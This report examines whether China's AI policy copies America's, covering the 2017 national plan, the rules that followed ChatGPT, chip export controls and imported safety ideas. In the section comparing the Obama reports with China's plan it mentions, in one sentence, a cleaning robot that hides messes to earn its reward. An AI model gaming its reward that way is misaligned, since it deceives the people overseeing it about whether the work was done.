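# Is China's AI policy derivative of America's, and how well do Americans understand Chinese thinking about AI?

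## What does it mean to call China's AI policy derivative?

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the technology as a national priority. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI development plan that aimed to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. Chinese regulators have since written rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and in August 2025 the State Council set out AI Plus, a program to promote the use of AI across the economy and government. Over the same years, American companies stayed ahead in the most capable models, and the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Observers disagree about how much China takes its direction on AI from the United States.

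That disagreement involves three claims. The first is that Chinese AI policy is derivative, meaning that it largely follows American plans, technology and fears. The second is that China's leaders are divided, wanting dominance in AI but fearing what winning a race with the United States would bring. The third is that Americans understand little of this.

Nobody prominent seems to have called China's AI policy derivative in those words. Published claims are narrower and mostly about companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, one of a dozen specialists the journalist Thompson (2026) consulted for *How China Thinks About AI*, says that Chinese AI labs regard themselves as fast followers that let others find the way and then copy quickly and cheaply. That could be true of the labs even if the State Council made policy independently. At least one specialist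 has presented Beijing as leading the way on regulation (Sheehan, 2023, *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*).

There is less evidence that the leadership is divided, because it argues in private. Public statements of fear about AI are easy to find. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten the country's political security. But fearing that AI will be used against the Party is different from fearing winning the AI race.

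As for American misunderstanding, Thompson describes repeatedly hearing clever people in the AI industry say "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend a strategy that depends on what China will do. Their admission of ignorance doesn't show that they are wrong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* makes the more specific complaint that Americans judge the contest by their own preferred measures (test results, data centers, how soon human-level AI arrives) and seldom by the ones the Chinese emphasize.

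### The two countries' models in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The usual Chinese equivalent, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every task. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The makers of closed models sell access to them but don't release the parameters. In this report, export controls are American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

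American companies lead, and their lead has recently grown. In early December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) (roughly, "Chinese models all fall out of the top ten: has the gap widened again?"). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was 4 points in January, but the two gaps aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis has since changed the test to favor unpublished questions and long, multi-step tasks. Better evidence of a growing lead is that the top American score recently rose by 7 points in little over a month, while the top Chinese score rose by 1.

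Estimates usually put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found it about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). A few months earlier, CAISI had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI calculated that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to fourteen.

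These estimates change with each release. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, Chan (2026) wrote in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that the gap was smaller than people had believed and perhaps still narrowing. By late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Some published figures make the gap between American and Chinese models look trivial. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a difference of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent. The choice of test probably explains part of this. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a well-known public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91 percent against 95.5 for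 OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 42 percent against 78. Scores on old public tests cluster near the top, and developers can tune their models for those tests.

A lag of this size gives Chinese labs and officials time to watch an American product succeed before they commit themselves. It is therefore nearly always possible that they are following America's lead in what they do next, but it takes more evidence to tell whether they are.

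### Who makes AI policy in China

The National People's Congress, the legislature, formally sits above the State Council, but in practice its delegates have little leverage and the Communist Party decides. The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior figures under Xi Jinping, sets the direction. The State Council is one step below the Politburo, and *China's New AI Plan* (Zhang, 2025) describes it as the supreme coordinating body for 26 ministries and 31 province-level governments.

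Agencies under the State Council compete to lead AI policy, and the lead agency has changed with the politics of the time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces these changes. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 plan, which it handled as an ordinary research program. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, originally the regulator of online content, became the main rule-maker, and companies now file their generative AI services with it (64 in 2023, 238 in 2024). Then the economy weakened, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, gained influence. It was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the Cyberspace Administration. Chinese officials measure influence partly by signature order, and budgets and careers depend on it. The planning agency now coordinates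 AI Plus. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles manufacturing and telecommunications, and Chen's Ministry of State Security handles espionage and political threats.

Companies also influence China's AI policy. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and model outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other firms lobbied quietly, and the version released in July was softer. Jeffrey Ding, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the idea of a top-down, monolithic Chinese approach to AI a myth, since agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments all pursue their own interests.

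The central government often gives these bodies few instructions. The AI Plus document sets targets, such as 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but provides no objective way to measure them. Zhang notes that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 specifies bureaucratic procedures in far more detail. The Chinese method relies on the ambition of provincial officials, who study the text, work out what their superiors will reward, and write their own plans.

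When China's leadership announced AI Plus at its economic conference in 2024, the initiative was "more like a policy meme" than a policy, in Singer and Sheehan's phrase. Liaoning, a province in the industrial northeast, responded before the full text came out by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. That was to come from Shenyang's heavy industry and Dalian's technology firms.

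Money follows the same route. After the 2017 plan, provinces and cities built research parks and offered subsidies, each hoping to become a national AI hub. The state had been setting up government venture capital funds since 2005, with an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018. Officials could now use them to invest in AI, including in inland regions where private investors were scarce. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The plan can't explain the whole increase, because it came out halfway through 2017 and private investors supplied much of the money.

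Other phrases in central documents have little effect at first. In July 2024 the Party called for a system to supervise AI safety, but months later there was still no clear sign of an institution to do it. So even if a drafter in Beijing copied a paragraph from an American plan, its effect would depend on what ministries and provinces did with it.

### Four senses of "derivative"

A policy is derivative here if it would have been different, later or absent without a foreign model or event. Since we can't observe what would have happened otherwise, the evidence has to come from timing, shared wording, what the drafters say, and signs of where Chinese policy was already heading. "Derivative" can mean at least four things, and which evidence matters most depends on which meaning someone has in mind.

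The plainest sense of "derivative" is that Chinese drafters copied an American document. Showing this would require an American text that appeared early enough for them to use, and a distinctive feature shared by both texts, such as an unusual category, a list in the same order, or a figure with no Chinese source. Shared enthusiasm for talent and research funding would not be enough. A drafter's admission would be stronger evidence than any of these similarities. An earlier Chinese document with the same content would refute the charge, and Ding reports that crucial elements of the 2017 plan have their roots in previous Chinese science and technology plans.

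A government can also react to an American event without copying American wording. The obvious candidates for such an event are the export controls of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT the next month. The evidence for such a reaction would be a change of course soon afterwards, officials or advisers who cite the event as their reason, and no sign of the change beforehand. But other events at the same time can also explain a change. China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. Singer and Sheehan attribute the looser AI rules of 2023 to both the technological shock and the slump. If regulators had already decided to loosen the rules for economic reasons before ChatGPT appeared, the case for an American cause would fail.

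It is mostly companies that follow American technical paths, but this becomes policy when state money and targets support the same path. Evidence of this would be an American lab demonstrating a method, Chinese labs adopting it some months later, and ministries then funding it. The most direct way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported Chinese labs doing this to their models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out that the same labs also publish real innovations, including ways to train and run models with less computing power and memory. If the state backed an approach that American companies had passed over, that would be evidence against calling its policy derivative in this sense.

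Those efficiency methods also show why it helps to distinguish the senses of "derivative". The engineering is original, but Chinese labs have worked so hard on it partly because American export controls left them short of chips, so the work is also partly a reaction to Washington.

Lastly, Chinese officials might adopt American concepts, such as AGI as the goal or the AI race, in which two countries compete to reach one decisive capability first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies used the race story to win favorable policy at home. Showing that Chinese officials had adopted it would require official Chinese texts that use the idea in the American sense, after the Americans did, and decisions that rest on it. A professor's translation of a fashionable phrase is weak evidence. If officials used the same word to mean something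 else, the claim would fail.

Even ideas that China did import may not have come from America. Around January 2025, sixteen Chinese companies published safety commitments that closely resembled those that companies from around the world had made earlier at a summit in Seoul.

Resemblance alone does not make a policy derivative in any of the four senses. AI needs chips, electricity, data and trained people wherever anyone builds it, so two governments that had never read each other's plans would still write similar headings. The AI Plus document came out 34 days after the American AI Action Plan, and both promote open-source AI and better scientific datasets. The timing does not show that the Chinese drafters copied, because Singer and Sheehan had already described AI Plus, including Liaoning's target, in a paper published on July 17, 2025, before the American plan came out. Zhang traces both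 countries' interest in open source to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek early that year. Beijing concluded that its open-source developers were an advantage worth supporting, and Washington concluded that it needed leading open models of its own.

An account from one of the drafters supports the same conclusion. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped write the AI Plus document, said the drafters agreed that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk. The Trump administration, whose plan opens with an attack on red tape, might have said something similar. But the Chinese scholar Zhang Linghan had already used almost the same phrase as the title of an analysis of the earlier generative AI rules, and Singer and Sheehan describe it as common in Party circles.

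The United States can also borrow from China. *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy* (2025), by DataGovHub, a research group at George Washington University, describes the American government's moves to centralize data as a misguided imitation of China.

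## Was China's 2017 AI plan copied from the Obama White House?

The best-documented claim that China copied American AI policy concerns the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China released on July 20, 2017. The Obama administration had published three reports on AI in the last months of 2016, and some American observers concluded that the Chinese drafters had worked from them.

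### The American reports and the Chinese plan

The broadest of the American reports is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies. It covers regulation, research, fairness, safety and weapons. Most of its 23 recommendations are modest, such as asking agencies to release more data, monitor AI progress abroad, and bring in technical experts when they write rules. A companion volume, the council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), lists seven priorities for federal research money, with particular attention to work that companies were unlikely to fund. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), published that December by the Executive Office of the President, covers AI's effect on jobs. Researchers'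 estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent, and the report recommends better schooling, retraining and a stronger safety net. All three reports state that anyone may copy and translate them.

DigiChina, a project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, published an English version of the Chinese plan, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks of the original. The plan covers topics from quantum computing to elder care and polar robots, and it sets goals for three dates.

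| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation center | 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

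The money figures are minimum targets for gross output, meaning everything an industry sells to final users and to other industries, not government budgets. The dollar conversions come from Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), which also compared the targets with an estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. On that estimate, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the 2020 goal. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later suggested that even the plan's drafters might call such targets "educated guesses".

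### The case for copying

Seven weeks after the plan came out, Foreign Policy made the charge in a headline, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017). The following February, the New York Times published *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, in which Metz (2018) called the plan "remarkably similar" to the Obama reports. Metz wrote that both governments meant to put more long-term money into research and to enlarge the pool of AI researchers by teaching more students and recruiting abroad. Both also urged companies to share technology and data. Metz quoted Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who said the 2016 American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy.

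Kania had helped translate the plan, so her opinion carries weight. But she had also co-written the Foreign Policy article, so the two best-known statements of the case both rely on her. Metz quotes no one who worked on the plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a long analysis published alongside the translation, doesn't mention the Obama reports, though Kania wrote a third of it.

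Much of Metz's article is about Washington. In it, a former Obama official and people from the AI industry complained that the Trump White House was doing little to follow up the 2016 reports, while its budget proposed cutting science and technology research by 15 percent. A story about China carrying out a plan that America had shelved suited that complaint. The story could still be true, but the resemblance between China's plan and the American reports needs checking.

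Chinese texts provide better evidence. The plan's drafters wrote near the beginning that the major developed countries were "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies" for AI, and concluded that China had to treat AI as a national strategy too. They didn't name the United States. But researchers from the internet company Tencent and from an institute under China's industry ministry wrote in a 2017 book that no country had issued more AI strategies and policy reports than America. They added, in Ding's translation, that China "followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy". Researchers who followed foreign plans this closely had almost certainly read the Obama reports, and the plan's drafters probably had too.

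### How similar are the documents?

The resemblance is closest on research funding and training, which any government would put in an AI plan. Canada had committed $125 million, partly to attract researchers, and South Korea close to $1 billion. The Chinese government had made similar commitments before the Obama reports existed. *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He 2017) reviewed China's existing policies a month before the plan came out. In April and May 2016, Chinese ministries had issued plans for robotics and AI that emphasized research funding, changes to university curricula and international collaboration, and the government was already recruiting talent from overseas. The May plan also prioritized open-source algorithms. These earlier policies account for most of the similarities on Metz's list.

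Neither government said how much it would spend on future research. The Americans reported that federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and recommended a "steady increase". They argued on economic grounds that companies do too little basic research because a company that does it bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. The Chinese drafters appealed to the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings".

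The two governments' research priorities are more revealing. The American priorities include human-AI collaboration, shared datasets, and benchmarks. The Chinese plan organizes research around five fields: big data intelligence, cross-media intelligence (reasoning across text, images and sound), swarm intelligence (many people or machines solving a problem together), hybrid human-machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. This unusual list has a Chinese source. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) gives the same five fields in almost the same order. Pan Yunhe belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which proposed a national project called AI 2.0. In November 2017 Pan became head of the committee that advises the government on carrying out the plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.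 Pan's article came out in December 2016, so Pan could have read the October reports first, but only hybrid human-machine intelligence has an obvious American counterpart.

On workforce policy, the American research plan calls only for a study of how many AI specialists the country would need. The Chinese plan calls for AI majors, new AI institutes at selected universities, and programming lessons in schools. It has one paragraph on retraining displaced workers, while the White House devoted most of a report to those workers.

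Both governments wrote about AI safety and ethics, but they worried about different things. The Obama reports warn of unfair or unexplained decisions about individuals, and they borrow an example from AI researchers of a cleaning robot that hides messes to earn its reward. The Chinese plan calls for AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable" and promises the first ethical norms by 2020 and the first laws by 2025. The Obama reports contain nothing comparable to the Chinese plan's expectation that AI will "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and so help the state maintain social stability.

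The military sections hardly overlap. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 White House report, treats autonomous weapons largely as a legal and ethical problem. It insists that they comply with international humanitarian law and recommends a single government-wide policy on them. China's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* calls for merging military and civilian research so that AI can support command decisions and defense equipment, and it sets no limits on autonomous weapons.

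The plan is best known for its numerical targets, but the Obama reports contain no output goals and no date for leading the world. The targets, too, had a Chinese precedent in the ministries' AI plan of May 2016, which aimed for a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan.

The two governments sound closer on the role of the state than one might expect. The White House wrote that the private sector would be "the main engine of progress on AI". China's plan made "market-dominant" one of its four basic principles and left the choice of technical approach to companies. But it gave the state much more to do, including building industrial parks, cultivating leading companies and pushing AI into courts, farms and hospitals. The White House saw its job as funding research, watching over safety and fairness, and convening discussions.

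### What else could have produced the plan?

Much of China's AI policy was in place before 2017. One account traces it to 2006, when a 15-year science plan listed smart sensors, smart robots and virtual reality among its frontier technologies. The May 2016 AI plan, which CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, carried out a 2015 State Council instruction. Some Chinese specialists may even date the 2017 plan itself to 2015. Synced (2020) describes a survey by AI researchers from 12 Chinese institutions that gives the plan's dates as 2015–2030, though these may only be the years the plan covers.

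Ding concludes that the State Council's plan formalized a push that was already under way. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan, and in March 2017 the country's first national laboratory for deep learning (the technique behind most recent progress in AI) opened at the search company Baidu. In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, an August 2017 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Laskai thought Chinese officials very likely already knew that AI was a priority. The Obama reports noted that by 2013 Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on deep learning than Americans were.

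In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's mastery of the game a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee used the same phrase in an essay for the Asia Society. Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped around the time of the first Obama report, but the biggest spike of 2016 came right after Lee Sedol's defeat.

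AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* counts that match among the plan's causes. The match came too late to have prompted the plan, because the science minister, Wan Gang, had announced in March that one was coming. At most, it made the final draft more ambitious.

The earlier match doesn't explain everything either. In July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol lost, the Chinese government announced 15 science "megaprojects", a label that brings substantial funding, and AI wasn't one of them. AI became the sixteenth in February 2017, after all three Obama reports were out. This sequence supports Kania's view better than anything in the plan's wording does, but it is circumstantial, because the Academy of Engineering's proposal could have been moving through the bureaucracy for months.

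Rivalry between ministries also shaped the plan. The planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration had shared responsibility for the May 2016 AI plan. The 2017 plan put its implementing office inside the science ministry and, as Ding points out, didn't mention the other three agencies. Laskai read this as the science ministry's attempt to regain control over high technology from other ministries and the academies. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, who worked with Rogier Creemers, described the ministry as waning and noticed that the plan tied AI to nearly every other major science program. Creemers thought some passages were there only "to soothe ruffled feathers" in the bureaucracy. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own three-year AI plan.

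This rivalry helps explain who controlled the plan and why it covers so much, but it doesn't rule out American influence. A ministry can argue for a larger budget by pointing to what foreign governments are doing, and the plan's opening pages would have served that purpose well.

### In which sense was the plan derivative?

The evidence does not support the charge that China's 2017 AI plan was copied from an American document. Everything the two texts share is either common to national AI plans or present in earlier Chinese plans, and the 2017 plan's most distinctive list came from a Chinese engineer.

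The case that China was reacting to American events is stronger. China would have had a national AI policy without the Obama reports, since it already had one in May 2016. But the reports probably helped turn AI from one item in industrial policy into a State Council priority, and sped up that change. AlphaGo probably did the same, and it was partly an American event because Google owned DeepMind. Nobody outside the drafting process can say which mattered more. Ding calls it only a "reasonable hypothesis" that American strategy partly inspired the plan's drafting, and warns that the idea may be mirror-imaging, or assuming that a foreign government reasons like one's own.

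Some evidence suggests that the state was following American technology. The drafters admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In October 2017 the science ministry set a target of developing AI chips with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of the M40, made by the American company Nvidia. However, the plan's five research fields didn't come from an American company's program.

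Of the ideas in China's plan, the AI race is the least likely to have come from the Obama reports. The reports favored keeping America a world leader, but they recommended monitoring other countries' progress and cooperating with them. The Chinese plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and spoke of building a "first-mover advantage". Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, when the plan came out and people in the US technology and defense industries read it.

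## How far has Chinese policy followed American events since ChatGPT?

The Commerce Department announced its export controls on October 7, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Chinese policy changed after both events. It changed again after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, appeared in April 2026. In each case China may have copied an American policy, reacted to an American event in its own way, or done what it was about to do anyway.

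### ChatGPT and the 2023 rules

Before ChatGPT, many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, or even passed it in some areas. Singer and Sheehan trace this confidence to successes such as facial recognition, where Chinese companies dominated the world market. ChatGPT was a shock because it belonged to a branch of AI in which China turned out to be behind.

China's first regulatory response to ChatGPT was strict. In April 2023, a month after Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users only, the Cyberspace Administration published its draft rules for generative AI, which set an impossible standard of accuracy. The agency followed the routine it had developed for its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and adapted the algorithm registry it had set up for them. It had no American text to copy, because Washington had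 no binding rules for chatbots. ChatGPT explains why China was writing rules for generative AI in early 2023, but not why the draft was so strict.

The softer final text of July 2023 looks more like an American effect. The Cyberspace Administration accepted many of the changes scholars proposed in the three months between the two versions. A standards committee, TC260, then spelled out what developers had to do to comply, and the government put off plans for a comprehensive AI law. The argument that failing to develop was the real danger must have been more persuasive once ChatGPT had shown how far behind China was.

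The economic slump also pushed regulators toward looser rules. Protests against pandemic lockdowns in November and December 2022 had made a recovery more urgent. But neither the slump nor ChatGPT easily explains the April draft, since regulators wrote it when the economy was already weak and ChatGPT was already famous. The draft does show that they had not settled on looser rules before ChatGPT appeared. China most likely reacted to ChatGPT slowly, after Chinese scholars and companies had used the American lead and the weak economy to argue against the draft.

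### Chip controls and homemade chips

In late 2022 the export controls seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI, because training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips. At first they did less damage than Beijing feared, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek relied on one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

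China's drive to make its own chips is older than these controls. The Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020 already made technological self-reliance a national priority. In 2018, a few weeks after American sanctions hit the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, Xi warned a group of top scientists that China could not buy or beg for chips and other core technologies. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, recounts this in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of essays on that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Alibaba and Baidu had both designed AI chips before October 2022. The new controls added urgency to a policy that began before the ZTE sanctions but was already partly a reaction to Washington.

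The effect of the controls is easier to see in the engineering. People who work with Huawei's AI chips told Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, that the chips were roughly two generations behind the best international ones. Huawei compensates by wiring together huge numbers of them, which is extra work no company would take on if it could buy better chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which debuted at the conference, links up to 8,192 chips so that they behave like one very large computer.

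Chinese labs still prefer American hardware when they can get it. Graylin and colleagues report that Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips, but that most training of leading models relies on advanced Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Graylin concludes that the export controls do hurt Chinese companies, but that tightening them further would achieve less because the companies have now organized themselves around the chip shortage.

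The controls may also have pushed Chinese developers toward open models, which the American government cannot switch off. Jin and colleagues counted "forks" of projects related to large language models on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to work on. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the chip controls. After 2022 Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

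These are correlations, and anything else that drew Chinese developers to open models in the same weeks would produce the same pattern. The government's support for open source predates the controls. A 2015 strategy called Internet Plus encouraged open, collaborative innovation, and the Five-Year Plan that began in 2021 promoted open-source communities. American pressure probably made open source more valuable to a government that already favored it.

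Some Chinese specialists doubt that pressure reliably makes China stronger. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, says in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that such an effect is possible but "not automatic." Cai expects higher costs first, then a push to find substitutes, and a jump in capability only after a long time, if at all. Cai warns that the gap could become entrenched if companies duplicate one another's work or produce poor substitutes.

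### Why Chinese labs follow American ones

Chinese labs follow American labs more closely than Chinese ministries follow American ones. Once an American lab has demonstrated a method, its rivals can skip many of the failed experiments that came before it, and they often have a technical report to start from.

At a Beijing panel discussion in March 2024, Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, described reacting to OpenAI's video model, Sora. Li had considered ByteDance's own video generator, PixelDance, better than any rival until OpenAI showed Sora that February. After reading OpenAI's report, Li thought the main innovation was replacing one component with a transformer, the neural network design that language models use. Li didn't find this revolutionary, and concluded that ByteDance had to move quickly. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence,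 told the same audience that China needed to "move from follower status to breakthroughs and leadership." *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024), written for the newsletter ChinaTalk under the pseudonym Bit Wise, includes a translation of the panel.

According to Chorzempa, the Chinese labs take the same approach to safety. They see American companies working on the hard problems of security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and "think they can piggyback on that work," he told Thompson. Graylin's conversations in Shanghai also suggested that most leading Chinese labs treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, not as a research priority. Several people there blamed the chip controls, because a lab short of computing power has less to spare for testing.

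This plan should work well for published research, since a lab can reuse any training method that an American company has described. It works less well for security, because American companies protect their strongest models partly by controlling who can use them, and a lab that publishes its model's parameters gives up that control. The plan also assumes that Americans will solve these problems and publish the answers before Chinese models are capable enough to need them, and a lag of six to nine months leaves little time for that.

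Following of this kind is mostly a business decision, but public money now supports some of it. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on the expectation that the state will back it. Cai describes China's effort so far as a race to catch up with America's closed models, and thinks new American restrictions on Chinese models would turn it into a contest over whose open models the world uses. Chinese labs would have less reason to follow others in that contest.

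### Imported safety ideas

The evidence for copying is strongest in AI safety. The best example is a set of safety commitments from sixteen Chinese companies, which came out about eight months after similar commitments from Seoul. Until about 2023, the Chinese term for AI safety, *anquan*, which also means security, mostly referred to controlling content. Senior academics with government connections then began to write about catastrophic risks, including the loss of human control over AI.

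They had been reading and meeting Western researchers. Several Chinese outlets quickly translated and analyzed interviews with well-known figures such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Bit Wise. In March 2024 Zhang, Li and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council, attended a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists drafted a statement on red lines for AI. Soon afterwards, Zhang mentioned having once heard that 95 percent of research spending on nuclear plant equipment went to safety, and suggested that AI developers might spend 10 or 15 percent, since their technology could also lead to human extinction.

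Western scientists also urged China to set up an AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States. In February 2025, a group of Chinese organizations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris and described it as China's counterpart to those institutes. Although the label is borrowed, the organization is structured differently. Paul Triolo, who also reported from the Shanghai conference, describes it as a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies, and notes that China governs semiconductors and biotechnology in a similar way. The association's most capable evaluator, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds large models itself and has no evident legal power to inspect a company's model before release.

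Imported ideas have had less effect on binding standards. TC260's best-known AI standard sets out how companies can comply with the 2023 rules. Researchers at Tsinghua are working on international standards for safety testing, and a Beijing institute led by Zeng Yi has published a set of tests that covers catastrophic and even existential risks, but neither institution is a regulator. Triolo thinks Chinese thinking on safety has changed greatly since 2025, and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks at the conference "could have been written by me." At the same event, Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that safety in practice still meant security and control of information. Both can be right if the new ideas have influenced speeches and research institutes but not yet the officials who approve products.

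Few of these ideas are specifically American. The Seoul summit was international, Bengio is Canadian, and Britain set up the first safety institute.

### The response to Mythos

ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, but Chinese authorities saw Mythos as a threat. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published on July 8, cites two people who said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, had said publicly that China needed its own Mythos.

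The same story reported that over the previous month the Ministry of Commerce had been meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. They discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, open and closed, including some not yet released. Officials also raised the possibility of treating any leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offense, and of restricting who could invest in AI startups.

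The United States had just done something similar. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government relented. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), traces the order partly to a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on technologies essential to national security. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that the Chinese limits "would mirror recent moves in Washington."

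The timing makes imitation less likely than it first appears. The sources dated the talks with companies only to the past month, so the talks may have begun before or after the American order. Beijing was already trying to keep AI technology and people in China. By mid-2025 some DeepSeek employees had reportedly surrendered their passports. In April 2026 the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. In May, before the American order, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed keeping the most sensitive models off the market or restricting them to domestic use. Mythos could have influenced that proposal, but not the earlier surrender of passports. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarizes a second account of the ministry's consultations, which says that regulators wanted to stop the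 West from acquiring China's technology and star startups, a fear much older than Mythos.

The talks led to a proposal, published on October 16. In Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The ministries gave the public a month to comment but required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies immediately. A model would be restricted if it reached 2 trillion parameters or had certain world-leading capabilities, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026).

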